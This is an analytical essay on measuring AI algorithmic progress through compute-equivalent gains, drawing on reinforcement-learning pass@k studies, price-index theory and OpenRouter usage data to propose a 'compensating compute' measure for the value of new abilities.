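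A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. They have less evidence for their further claim that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning. To support it, they measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, but they did this for only two problems.

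They also point out that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain the right solution. A base model could therefore almost always produce the right answer eventually, so the more useful questions are how many attempts it takes and whether anybody can recognise the right one. A programmer with a good set of tests can run 128 programs and keep the one that works, but someone who needs a single answer to a mathematics problem may have no way to tell which attempt is right.

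Their results make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning unlocked the abilities they tested, because the base model already had them and could show them within a number of attempts that would be practical for a user. But the experiment varies the computation spent on answering, not on training, so it does not give a value for C′.

### Coverage can rise as well as fall

In later experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@k in some cases and lowered it in others. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems. On BoxNet, a puzzle task where the base model rarely succeeded, one-attempt success rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 rose from 34 to 51 percent. On a mathematics contest, pass@1024 fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

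The 2026 paper *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* attributes the losses mainly to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, rather than those it never solves. In its analysis, training commits the model to its most common approach, and the model stops using rarer approaches that would have worked.

Cheng and colleagues proved that even pass@1024 can rise without the model gaining a new ability. In their mathematical model, a solver picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Training that makes a rare but correct strategy more common raises pass@k without adding anything to the list. They also compared the strategies that the base and trained models used on 240 questions. In 12.7 percent of its responses, the trained model used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. This is weak evidence that the strategies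 were new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

In Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 (the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts) rose early in training and then levelled off, while success on one attempt kept climbing. They concluded that reinforcement learning first discovers new patterns of reasoning and then sharpens them. The later sharpening is clear from the numbers, but the early rise would also appear if the base model could already solve the additional problems given several thousand attempts.

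### A puzzle language that no model had seen

The best evidence for a new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025). They turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it, so the solutions could not have been in any model's training text. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

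Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because a program earned a reward only if it passed every test, and none did. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. After this stage, some programs passed every test, though still fewer than 1 percent. When the researchers went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model made almost no visible progress for about 450 steps, then improved suddenly and eventually solved the whole family of problems.

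The base model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, so its average success rate was very probably below one in 4,000. Drawing more samples from it could not practically have replaced this training, so the result is a counterexample to the view that reinforcement learning only improves the odds of what a model already does. It also shows that a method can look useless without the right reward.

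It is less clear that more pre-training would have failed to solve the puzzles. Sun and colleagues kept the base model fixed and did not test larger or longer-trained versions of it. They also tried several models on other families of these puzzles, and GPT-5 solved some of medium difficulty that the others could not. GPT-5 had itself had reasoning training, so this result does not show what pre-training alone could do, but a stronger model evidently can solve such puzzles without practising on them. The evidence therefore does not establish a ceiling on what pre-training can achieve.

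### Help from a stronger model

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's solutions, raises pass@k more consistently. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines distillation with reinforcement learning. Its method finds problems at the edge of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. The trained Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models had higher pass@256 than their base models.

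In both cases the smaller model receives information it did not have before, as a model with a browser does. The CEG can then look very large because it counts only the compute used to train the smaller model. Epoch AI makes the same criticism of regulations that count a student model's training compute but not its teacher's. Counting the teacher's training too would include the compute someone had already spent to reach the ability by another route. Davidson and colleagues add that learning from a larger model cannot improve the largest models, which have no such teacher. So distillation can raise a small model's ceiling without extending what the best models can do.

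### More pre-training or more reinforcement learning

The experiment closest to measuring C′ for reinforcement learning uses chess, where a computer can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on records of human games, then on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and finally by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They started reinforcement learning from models with different amounts of pre-training, so they could compare different ways of dividing the same total compute.

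Measured by success on one attempt, reinforcement learning was worth the compute it used, and increasingly so as the compute budget grew. For a model with 20 million parameters, its share of the best allocation rose from 5 to 32 percent. Measured by success within 16 attempts, reinforcement learning added little except in the smallest model, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute. On this second measure, pre-training could match reinforcement learning, sometimes with less compute.

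Because a chess position has a limited number of legal moves, Shen and colleagues could also track how training changed the probability of each one. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Training therefore did more than reinforce the model's existing preferences, although the model would already have chosen a move with a probability of a few percent occasionally.

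A mathematics test with a billion-parameter language model gave similar results. Versions with more pre-training improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after it. Shen and colleagues estimated ceilings only for their 20-million-parameter chess models, because the other runs were too short to show where scores would level off.

The chess models also kept improving with more pre-training, before any reinforcement learning. Within the range tested, there was no sign of a limit to the puzzle score that pre-training alone could reach. But the range was narrow, and the largest pre-training runs used only 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/4,000 of the compute used to train GPT-3.

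## Measuring from the old method or from the new one

All these experiments measure how much compute an older method would need to match a newer one. A researcher can also measure how little compute the newer method needs to match the older one. If the older method's score has a ceiling, the first amount may not be finite, but the second still is, provided that the newer method can reach the older one's score. Statisticians face a similar choice when they decide whether a price index should follow the goods people used to buy or the goods they buy now.

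### The old basket and the new basket

*The Early History of Price Index Research* (2013) traces the two standard choices of basket to Laspeyres, who in 1871 proposed pricing the earlier period's basket, and Paasche, who in 1874 proposed pricing the later period's. Each index divides the cost of its basket at the later prices by its cost at the earlier prices. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two.

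For the household that began hiring a video recorder in year 2, the Laspeyres index is 103.3 and the Paasche index is 100 × 300 / (240 + 4x), where x is the recorder's missing price in year 1.

| Missing price x | Laspeyres | Paasche | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| $29 | 103.3 | 84.3 | 93.3 |
| $90 | 103.3 | 50.0 | 71.9 |
| $1,000 | 103.3 | 7.1 | 27.0 |
| Rising without limit | 103.3 | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 |

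When a good is new, the Paasche index needs its reservation price, x, but the Laspeyres index does not. The Fisher index combines the two, so it also needs x. Diewert, Fox and Schreyer (2017), in *The Digital Economy, New Products and Consumer Welfare*, show that when a good disappears, the Laspeyres index needs a reservation price instead of the Paasche index, because the old basket contains a good with no later price.

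They also derive the error from leaving out a new good. The matched-goods index exceeds the true Paasche index by the good's share of later spending multiplied by the percentage gap between its reservation price and its inflation-adjusted later price. The recorder takes 17.3 percent of spending, and its later price of $13 is $12.58 in year 1 money. A reservation price of $29 is about 131 percent higher, so the matched-goods index is about 22.6 percent too high. The error in the Fisher index is roughly half as large.

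*The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert 2021) explains why economists average the Laspeyres and Paasche indices. The Laspeyres index is an upper limit on the rise in the cost of the old standard of living, because a household can always keep that standard by buying the old basket. The Paasche index is a lower limit on the rise in the cost of the new standard. The Russian economist Konüs proved in 1924 that for some standard between the two, the true index lies between the Laspeyres and Paasche figures. An average is therefore a good approximation when the two figures are close. With an infinite x, the limits are 103.3 and zero, so they provide almost no information, and the Fisher index is zero, which is not a sensible estimate.

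But the Paasche figure of zero is only a lower limit. The CES formula gave a finite cost of living even with an infinite reservation price, because a household without the recorder would spend its money on other things. The Paasche index ignores this substitution and keeps four months of recorder hire in the basket, whatever the price.

### Paying for a good and being paid to give it up

Economists also express the two directions in terms of income. The compensating variation is the most a person would pay for a beneficial change, and paying it leaves them as well off as before. The equivalent variation is the least they would accept to go without the change, and receiving it leaves them as well off as the change would have. Mishan and Quah (2007) apply both to a new good. The compensating variation is then the most a consumer could pay for the right to buy the good at the market price, and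 the equivalent variation is the least they would accept to give up that right. Mishan and Quah add that the equivalent variation is the compensating variation for the reverse change.

For the buyers who spend a tenth of their $10,000 on a new good, the equivalent variation is $1,111 when σ is 2. This is the extra money they would need without the good to be as well off as they are with it. The compensating variation is $1,000, because with the good they could reach their old standard of living on $9,000. The two amounts are close here, but the gap grows as the good becomes harder to replace.

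| σ | Compensating variation | Equivalent variation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,000 | $1,111 |
| 1.2 | $4,095 | $6,935 |
| 1.05 | $8,784 | $72,253 |
| Approaching 1 | Approaches $10,000 | Rises without limit |

The compensating variation cannot exceed the $10,000, since nobody can pay more than they have. The equivalent variation has no such limit. A patient with a fatal infection may pay all their savings for a cure but refuse any sum to go without it. The drug's compensating variation then equals those savings, while its equivalent variation is infinite.

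### One pair of curves, two answers

The same thing can happen with compute. Suppose an old method scores 60C/(C + 1) on a test and a new method scores 100C/(C + 1), where C is training compute in some convenient unit. The old method has a ceiling of 60 and the new one 100.

At C = 1, the old method scores 30 and the new one scores 50. The old method reaches 50 when 60C = 50(C + 1), which gives C = 5, so the CEG is 5. At C = 4, the new method scores 80, which is above the old method's ceiling. There is no CEG in this case because no amount of compute would bring the old method to 80.

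Now we start from the old method at C = 4, where it scores 48. The new method reaches 48 when 100C = 48(C + 1), which gives C = 0.92. It therefore matches the old method with about 4.3 times less compute.

| Compute C | Old score | New score | Extra compute for old to match new | Compute saved when new matches old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 5× | 2.3× |
| 1.4 | 35 | 58.3 | 25× | 2.6× |
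| 1.5 | 36 | 60 | None is enough | 2.7× |
| 4 | 48 | 80 | None is enough | 4.3× |
| 100 | 59.4 | 99.0 | None is enough | 68× |

The fourth column is 5/(3 − 2C), which grows without limit as C approaches 1.5. The last column is (2C + 5)/3, which is finite at every level of compute. It keeps growing because the old method gains less and less as it nears its ceiling, while the new one can reach the same scores with little compute. Taking the geometric mean of the two, as Fisher did, gives 3.4 at C = 1 but is impossible at C = 4, where the fourth column has no value.

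A developer whose product only needs to score 48 could reasonably use the 4.3 to decide how much to save. But the figure doesn't depend on how the new method scores above 48, so it would be the same whether the new method scored 49 or 100 at C = 4. A version that followed the new curve up to 48 and then stopped improving would also have a reverse gain of 4.3, although at C = 4 it would be no better than the old method.

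The reverse figure can make a method look like a step backwards. If a technique enables a new ability but raises the compute needed for old tasks by 10 percent, its reverse gain is 0.91. The household's Laspeyres index has the same fault, since it rose in the year the recorder arrived.

### Growth of 63 percent a year, or none

The choice of reference matters even when every CEG is finite. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Developers train each new model with more compute than the last but keep the design the same. The CEG of these models grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary "dense" Transformers, which use the whole network for every piece of text.

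The difference comes from the LSTM's flatter scaling curve. The training compute of notable models has risen about 4.1-fold a year. On the fitted curves, making a Transformer run 4.1 times as large multiplies the LSTM's disadvantage by about 1.7, close to the 1.63 that Gundlach and colleagues report. If the disadvantage grew by 63 percent a year, ten years of larger runs would add a measured efficiency gain of about 130-fold without any new ideas.

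The estimate of zero growth is less certain than the general point. Gundlach and colleagues took the constant factor of 2 from earlier research and used it as a rough upper figure. Forethought cites two later studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. If either is right, the CEG against dense Transformers also rises over time. But each model in the series has a CEG of exactly 1 when measured against its own design, so some reference always gives no growth.

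Extending the 63 percent into the future therefore means forecasting how badly LSTMs would do on ever larger budgets. The forecast may be correct, but nobody is planning to train those LSTMs. A developer deciding whether to pay for more research needs to know what new methods would add to the ones already in use.

### Does a new paradigm mean infinite effective compute?

The same ambiguity led to a misunderstanding about a forecast of how quickly AI might improve once it automates its own research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that effective compute has been rising about tenfold a year. At that rate, thirty years of progress in one year would require a 10³⁰-fold improvement in efficiency. According to the paper, such progress would more likely come from a major paradigm shift that brings "massive progress without significant increases in effective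 compute".

In an online discussion, a reader found this confusing because an AI system that becomes more capable has, by definition, gained effective compute. The reader asked whether the forecast meant that no amount of compute in the old paradigm would be enough.

The reply used a finite example, a hypothetical paradigm in which each doubling of compute improves capability as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Ten doublings of effective compute are a factor of about 1,000 in the new paradigm's terms, but 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, in today's terms. Both numbers measure the same progress in different units.

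This answers the reader's question as long as the old methods could eventually reach the new level. If their ceiling is below it, there is no figure in today's terms, but the figure in the new terms is still about 1,000. In the two-curve example, the old method at C = 4 is worth 0.92 units of new-method compute, and the new method is worth 4. Measured in new units, switching methods therefore raises effective compute by a factor of 4.3, which is the reverse figure again. A figure for effective compute is incomplete without the name of the method used as the unit, just as a sum of money is incomplete without a currency. Unlike two currencies, though, the two methods may have no exchange rate between them.

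### Apples, oranges and pears

Even finite gains may not multiply together. One commentator on AI forecasts gave the example of a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after. Multiplying the three gains gives 1,000, but the farm's total fruit harvest has grown only tenfold. The commentator argued that much algorithmic progress is like this, because a technique helps with whatever matters at the time and may be irrelevant a few years later.

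Multiplying the headline CEGs of two techniques could mislead if they help with different tasks. Toolformer's tools had a CEG above 20 on mathematics and about 1 on translation. If another technique had a CEG of 20 on translation and 1 on mathematics, a model with both would have a CEG of about 20 on each task, not the 400 obtained by multiplying the headline figures.

Similar estimates can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how long it takes for the required compute to halve, which are 8 months, 6 months and 7½ months. The first two are for training a model and the third is for running one, so their agreement is not evidence that any of them is right.

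A participant in the discussion replied that most recognised improvements, such as the move from LSTMs to Transformers, continue to help at larger scales. This is a fair reply for a general measure such as loss. But Forethought mentions a study in which filtering the training data helps at small scales and becomes harmful with enough compute.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from separate changes can fail to multiply even on a single measure. They estimated the value of several changes separately, mostly by removing one at a time from a modern Transformer. Multiplied together, the estimates implied a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They suggest that the parts of a modern design depend on one another. Similarly, a Model T engine might work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much engines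 have improved.

### Chaining through intermediate methods

Statisticians can partly remedy outdated baskets by chaining the index. A chained index compares year 1 with year 2, then year 2 with year 3, using a fresh basket for each link, and multiplies the results. Diewert (2021) gives two reasons to prefer it. In many economies, 2 or 3 percent of price quotes disappear each month, so a fixed basket soon becomes unrepresentative. Chaining also brings the Laspeyres and Paasche indices closer together if prices and quantities change fairly smoothly.

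Suppose the recorder's hire price halves to $6.50 in year 3 and no other price changes. The year 2 basket now costs $274 instead of $300, so the second link is 0.913 and the chained index falls from 103.3 to 94.4. An index that kept the year 1 basket would still be 103.3. The chained index includes the fall in price after the recorder's launch but not the value of the launch itself, because the first link leaves the recorder out.

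An AI researcher can likewise compare each method with the one just before it. In the two-curve example, a middle method might score 90C/(C + 1). To score 50, the old method needs 5 units of compute, the middle one 1.25 and the new one 1. The ratio of old to middle is 4 and the ratio of middle to new is 1.25. Their product is 5, the same as the direct comparison. The chained and direct comparisons always match at a fixed score that all three methods can reach, because the middle method's compute cancels out. For the same reason, chaining cannot help at a fixed score of 80. The middle method needs 8 units and the new one 4, but the old method still cannot reach 80.

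The chain can stay finite if the score changes from link to link. Suppose developers introduce the middle method at C = 1, where it scores 45. The old method would need 3 units to match that score, so the first link is 3/1 = 3. They introduce the new method at C = 4, where it scores 80. The middle method would need 8 units to match that, so the second link is 8/4 = 2. The product is 6, even though the old method can never score 80.

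This number is no longer a CEG, because with 24 units of compute (six times 4), the old method scores only 57.6. It also depends on which methods happened to come in between. If the middle method had a ceiling of 85 instead of 90, the same two comparisons would give links of 2.4 and 4, and a product of 9.7. With a ceiling of 75, the middle method could not score 80 either, so there would be no second link.

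So a chain stays finite when each method can still reach the score at which its successor is tested. Gundlach and colleagues' total gain of 3,360 is such a chain, measured at a single level of performance. It combines a factor of 352 for the move from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7 for a better balance between model size and training data, and about 2.6 for the remaining changes. Every link is finite because Gundlach and colleagues assume a shared floor. A chain also avoids counting larger runs as new ideas, because the link is 1 in a year when developers only scale up an existing design.

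A chain is most likely to work when progress is gradual, because each ceiling need only be a little higher than the last. But some abilities do not arrive gradually. With this morning's coin toss, any series of methods that leads to a model with web access must include a first method that can learn the result. The method before it can only guess, so it cannot match the new method once that does better than guessing. Adding more methods before or after the new one will not repair this link.

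## Valuing a new AI ability in units of compute

Every link in a chain of CEGs compares two methods on the same task. Economists' comparisons aren't limited to one good, because a household can spend the income that makes up for a missing video recorder on bread, train tickets or anything else.

For AI, the same question is how many times as much compute a user with only the older method would need to be as well off over all their tasks as they are with the new ability. We call this multiple the compensating compute. It can be finite even when no amount of compute would let the older method do the new task. Neither Feenstra nor the researchers who developed the CEG proposed such a measure, and nobody appears to have estimated one, so most of the figures below describe invented users.

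### An ability as a good

The comparison needs a counterpart for each part of the economists' calculation.

| Price index | AI |
|---|---|
| A good, such as the hire of a video recorder | An ability, such as writing an accurate briefing on today's news |
| One unit of the good | One task done successfully |
| Price in dollars | Compute used per success |
| Household income | The user's compute budget |
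| Reservation price | The compute per success at which the user stops asking for the task |

The price has to be per success because a failed attempt is worth little. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, describes a similar shift from the cost of a token to the cost of a successful outcome. If each attempt takes one unit of compute and one in four succeeds, the price of a success is four units on average, provided the user can recognise it. If one in forty succeeds, the price is 40 units. As the success rate falls towards zero, the price rises without limit, and a method that never succeeds has an infinite price.

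The "infinite" compute that Gundlach and colleagues mention is the amount needed to supply an ability, but the ability's value also depends on demand. Suppose a user would give up at most 30 units of compute for a news briefing. If the older method needed 31 units, the user would go without, and they would be no worse off if it needed a million units or could never write one.

### Compensating compute for one office

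Suppose an office can use 100 units of compute a day. Its old model summarises documents at one unit each but has no access to the web. A new model writes summaries at the same cost and can also produce news briefings, at four units each. The office's well-being is

(√summaries + √briefings)²,

which is a CES formula with σ equal to 2. With the new model, the office does best to order 80 summaries and 5 briefings, which gives a well-being of 125. With the old model it can only order 100 summaries, for a well-being of 100. It would need 125 summaries, and so 125 units of compute, to be as well off as with the new model. The compensating compute is 1.25.

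The next table shows what would happen if the old model could write briefings at some finite cost.

| Old model's compute per briefing | Multiple of the new model's | Briefings ordered per day | Compensating compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.11 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.06 | 1.22 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.0006 | 1.247 |
| No amount is enough | Undefined | 0 | 1.25 |

The second column grows without limit, while the last one levels off at 1.25. When a briefing takes 400 units of compute, the office orders one only every four or five years, so losing the option makes almost no difference.

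For any CES user, the answer is the inverse of Feenstra's correction to the cost of living:

compensating compute = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(σ−1)),

where s is now the share of compute that the user gives to the new ability once it is available. In the office, s is a fifth. The measure that Diewert and Feenstra use for the gain from a new product is this number minus one. They note that the same function can describe a company's output instead of a person's well-being, so the user could equally be a business that only cares how much it produces.

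| Share of compute on the new ability | σ = 3 | σ = 2 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| 20% | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |

A user who devotes a fifth of their compute to the new ability might need 12 percent more compute to make up for losing it, or more than nine times their current compute, depending on how easily other tasks can replace it.

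These multiples can be multiplied together, unlike CEGs for different tasks, as long as σ stays the same and we measure each multiple when its ability arrives. Suppose two abilities arrive in turn and each ends up with a fifth of the budget. If σ is 2, the first takes a quarter of the budget before the second exists, which gives a multiple of 1.33. The second then gives a multiple of 1.25. Their product is 1.67, the same multiple as if both had arrived at once and taken 40 percent of the budget between them.

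This valuation assumes that users face a price in compute, that more of the old abilities can substitute for the new one, that the gains from successive price cuts add up to a finite total, and that somebody can estimate σ.

### Does anyone face a price in compute?

Most users pay dollars for tokens. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) proposes a demand curve for this market, in which the price of a token depends on the model's quality and falls as the number sold rises. A consumer will buy only if the quality reaches the level they need. This suits an unlocked ability, because nobody will buy tokens for the task from a model below that level, however cheap they are. But the curve gives prices in dollars, which include the seller's profit. If profit margins differ between tasks, shares of spending will differ from shares of compute.

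A company with a fixed stock of chips must make trade-offs between uses of compute. While it uses a chip to generate briefings, it can't use that chip for summaries, so it must decide how many summaries a briefing is worth, whatever either would sell for.

The harder problem is that the office's budget is compute for running a model, while a CEG counts compute for training one. A developer trains a model once, however many tasks it later performs. One training run also produces many abilities together, so nobody can buy slightly less of just one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also separates the two kinds of compute. It models AI companies that use AI to do their own research, counts only the compute that runs the automated researchers, and leaves limits on training compute to later work.

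Converting between running compute and training compute requires a second exchange rate. Suppose that training the old model with ten times the compute halves the compute it needs per summary. A 1.25-fold increase in running compute is then equivalent to about a 2.1-fold increase in training compute, and a 9.3-fold increase to about a 1,700-fold increase. If larger training runs stopped reducing the compute needed for the old tasks, the new ability's value in running compute would still be finite, but it would have no equivalent in training compute.

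There is also no reason to expect one exchange rate for every size of run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects the usual formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor, because past algorithms have mostly favoured large runs. It offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only until the efficiency factor equals the training compute T, so capability can never exceed T². A developer therefore can't multiply a training run's effective compute by the office's 1.25. The premise holds for running compute, but for training compute it holds only with a conversion measured at the relevant scale.

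### Can more of the old make up for the new?

According to Tadepalli, standard models of research imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to replacing a strong model with many copies of a weak one.

Compensating compute requires only that the students' employer also wants work other than Radford's research, and that enough of this work from the students would make up for losing Radford. A large company with many products might accept such a trade, but a laboratory that wants only the research, like the one in Tadepalli's model, would not.

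The model divides AI research into many small tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks, α, that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the output per unit of compute on those tasks, and human researchers do the rest. Tadepalli sets σ to 0.61, so the tasks are complements: a large amount of one is of little use without the others. However much compute the laboratory has, its research output can't exceed

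L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where L is what the human staff could produce without AI.

If a laboratory's AI supplies 20 times as much labour as its staff but can do only half of the tasks, Tadepalli's formula puts the laboratory's output at 4.8 times what the staff would produce alone. No amount of compute could raise it above 5.9 times. The table shows how much compute the laboratory would need to match a slightly more capable AI.

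| Share of tasks AI can do | Output, relative to staff alone | Compute needed to match it with AI that can do half |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8 | 1× |
| 52% | 5.2 | 2.1× |
| 55% | 5.8 | 42× |
| 56% | 6.0 | None is enough |

A finite increase in compute can match a small gain in capability, because people still do the remaining tasks by hand. But a gain of six percentage points, from 50 to 56 percent of the tasks, is already too large for any amount of compute to match. The reverse comparison stays finite, as it did for the two scaling curves. A laboratory whose AI can do 56 percent of the tasks could give up about 63 percent of its compute and still produce as much as it did at 50 percent.

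These figures depend on the value of σ, which Tadepalli took from Epoch AI's model of AI automation. Other growth models use similar values, based on economy-wide data about capital and labour. Tadepalli tested only values from 0 to 0.83, all of which are below 1 and so make the tasks complements. This mattered little for the paper's own question, whether AI progress could accelerate itself, where uncertainty about σ alone accounted for about 2 percent of the uncertainty in the result. But when calculating compensating compute, the value of σ can determine whether any amount of compute would be enough.

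Still, it is sensible to treat tasks as complements in a single process where every step is necessary. Over a wider range of work, a user who can't complete one project can use the compute on another. The premise is therefore reasonable for a user with many separate uses for AI, but poor for one whose tasks all feed into the same product.

### Does the total stay finite?

The total is finite on a CES demand curve with σ above 1, but nobody has observed how users respond as the price of an ability rises towards infinity. Hausman's straight-line demand curve, which Diewert and Feenstra adapt to CES preferences, is a more cautious assumption. If a fifth of compute goes to the new ability, the two curves give the following results.

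| σ | Compensating compute, straight line | Compensating compute, CES |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| 1.5 | 1.08 | 1.56 |
| 1.1 | 1.11 | 9.3 |

With a straight-line demand curve, even a user with σ at 1.1 stops using the ability once its price slightly more than doubles. Almost all of the 9.3 therefore comes from demand at prices that nobody may ever have faced. If demand gets steeper as the quantity falls, as Hausman expected, 1.11 is a lower limit. The user's behaviour at ordinary prices supports that limit, but there is no comparable evidence for the 9.3.

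The usual argument that a new good has finite value is that people lived without it before it arrived. This argument is weaker when value is measured in compute rather than money. Extra income can buy anything on sale, but extra compute lets an old model do only more of what it already can, and an office may have all the summaries it can read.

Suppose the office's well-being from n summaries is 120n/(n + 20), which is 100 at 100 summaries and levels off at 120. If a new ability raises its well-being to 110, the office would need 220 summaries to reach that level without the ability, so the compensating compute is 2.2. If the ability raises well-being to 125, no number of summaries would be enough. This ceiling comes from the user's wants rather than the old method's scaling curve, but it affects the calculation in the same way.

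Epoch AI describes this kind of saturation in an essay on whether better algorithms will reduce spending on compute. A second mobile phone adds little because a person can use only one at a time. As computing became vastly cheaper, the share of the economy spent on computers rose from a negligible level in 1959 to about 1 percent by 2000, then fell. Epoch AI concludes that computing changed from a substitute for other goods, with an elasticity above 1, to a complement. It expects AI to avoid the same outcome only if new abilities, such as doing most remote work, open up new uses.

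Epoch AI's elasticity is between computing and everything else, so it can't be used as σ between two AI abilities. But the history suggests that σ can fall over time as users get enough of what they already have. A new ability would then be hardest to compensate for when the old ones are most plentiful. An office that is allowed to sell its spare compute can avoid this problem by turning the compensation into money. The amount of compute it needs then depends on the market price of compute as well as on what the old model can do.

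### Can anyone estimate σ?

The best available data come from the OpenRouter marketplace. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) collected weekly sales of the model versions on it from 2024 to 2026, along with their prices and benchmark scores. They estimated how strongly a version's share of tokens responds to its price. This price coefficient plays much the same role as σ, but it describes the choice between models rather than between abilities.

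To separate the effect of price from that of unmeasured quality, they tried using the release of DeepSeek's very cheap V3 and R1 models around January 2025 as a natural experiment, which gave a coefficient of 0.69. They then repeated the calculation for every other eight-week window in the data. Most windows gave a coefficient between 0.49 and 0.85, with the DeepSeek release in the middle, so its coefficient reflected only the ordinary tendency of more expensive models to sell fewer tokens.

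A coefficient of 0.69 also makes little sense for a profitable business, because a seller facing such weak competition could raise its price, serve fewer tokens and earn more. Zhang and colleagues suspect that expensive models have advantages the benchmarks miss, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Other ways of inferring the coefficient gave higher values. The last column below shows what each value would imply if σ between abilities had the same value, and the new ability took a fifth of compute.

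| Basis of the estimate | Price coefficient | Implied compensating compute |
|---|---|---|
| Price differences between models | 0.69 | No finite number |
| Sales after a model's own price changed | 0.87 (95% interval 0.36 to 1.49) | No finite number; 1.58 at the top of the interval |
| Profit margin, if the seller prices each version separately | 1.39 | 1.77 |
| Profit margin, if the seller prices its versions together | 1.87 | 1.29 |
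| Prices of models with different capabilities | 1.62 to 2.05 | 1.43 to 1.24 |

So data from a single marketplace give answers ranging from 1.24 to no finite number. The σ between abilities is probably lower still, because one coding model should replace another more easily than code replaces a translation. Zhang and colleagues divide usage into twelve categories but say their data can't identify substitution between those categories, which is needed to calculate compensating compute. OpenRouter's customers are mainly application developers who can switch models easily, so other users may respond less to price.

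A related estimate is just as unstable, because its conclusion reverses with the choice of model. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ between compute and thinking, whether human or artificial, in AI research. In its baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. In an alternative model that allows for the growing cost of the largest experiments, σ is about zero, meaning that one can hardly replace the other.

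The paper proposes randomised experiments to settle the matter, and a similar experiment could work for abilities. A company could deduct 10 percent more compute from randomly chosen teams' budgets each time they use one ability, then see how they reallocate the rest. If they used about 15 percent less of it relative to everything else, σ would be roughly 1.5. This would fill the largest gap in the evidence at ordinary prices but, like the cereal records, it wouldn't reveal demand at prices far above any that had been charged.

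### The same ability for different users

Even a perfect estimate would measure how much an ability is worth to somebody, not the technical power of the method behind it. If a briefing took two units of compute instead of four, the office would give a third of its compute to briefings, and the compensating compute would rise from 1.25 to 1.5, even though the old model would still be unable to write a briefing. A method that unlocks a remarkable ability that nobody has a use for would have a compensating compute of exactly 1.

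On OpenRouter, programming takes about 51 percent of the tokens the marketplace has classified, and translation takes 0.9 percent. Suppose token shares are a fair guide to shares of compute and σ is 1.5. If programming were the new ability, the average user of the marketplace would need about 4.1 times as much compute to be as well off without it. If translation were the new ability, they would need 1.02 times as much. But a translation agency that spent 90 percent of its compute on translation would need 100 times as much, and no amount of old-method compute could compensate an agency that only did translation.

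Users also differ in how much they care about quality within a task. Zhang and colleagues estimate that improving a model's capability by one standard deviation multiplies its share about 20-fold in programming but less than twofold in trivia. *State of AI* likewise finds that overall demand responds weakly to price, but that this average covers both businesses that will pay a lot for critical work and hobbyists who move quickly to cheaper models.

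These differences make a single figure for "users" ambiguous. Suppose two users have equal compute budgets and a σ of 1.5, but one uses half of their compute on the new ability and the other uses 1 percent. To do as well without the ability, the first would need 4 times their compute and the second 1.02 times. Compensating each of them exactly would take 2.5 times their combined compute. Giving both the same multiple, with neither left worse off, would take 4 times. An analyst who saw only their combined records would find that 25.5 percent of compute went to the new ability and calculate a multiple of 1.8, which is too low by either standard.

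### Abilities that harm other people

Suppose a criminal gang spends a fifth of its compute on a new ability to break into company networks. If its σ is 2, its compensating compute is 1.25, the same as for the office and its news briefings. This figure correctly measures what the ability is worth to the gang, but it leaves out the companies' losses. The companies did not choose how the gang spent its compute, so its demand curve does not reflect their interests.

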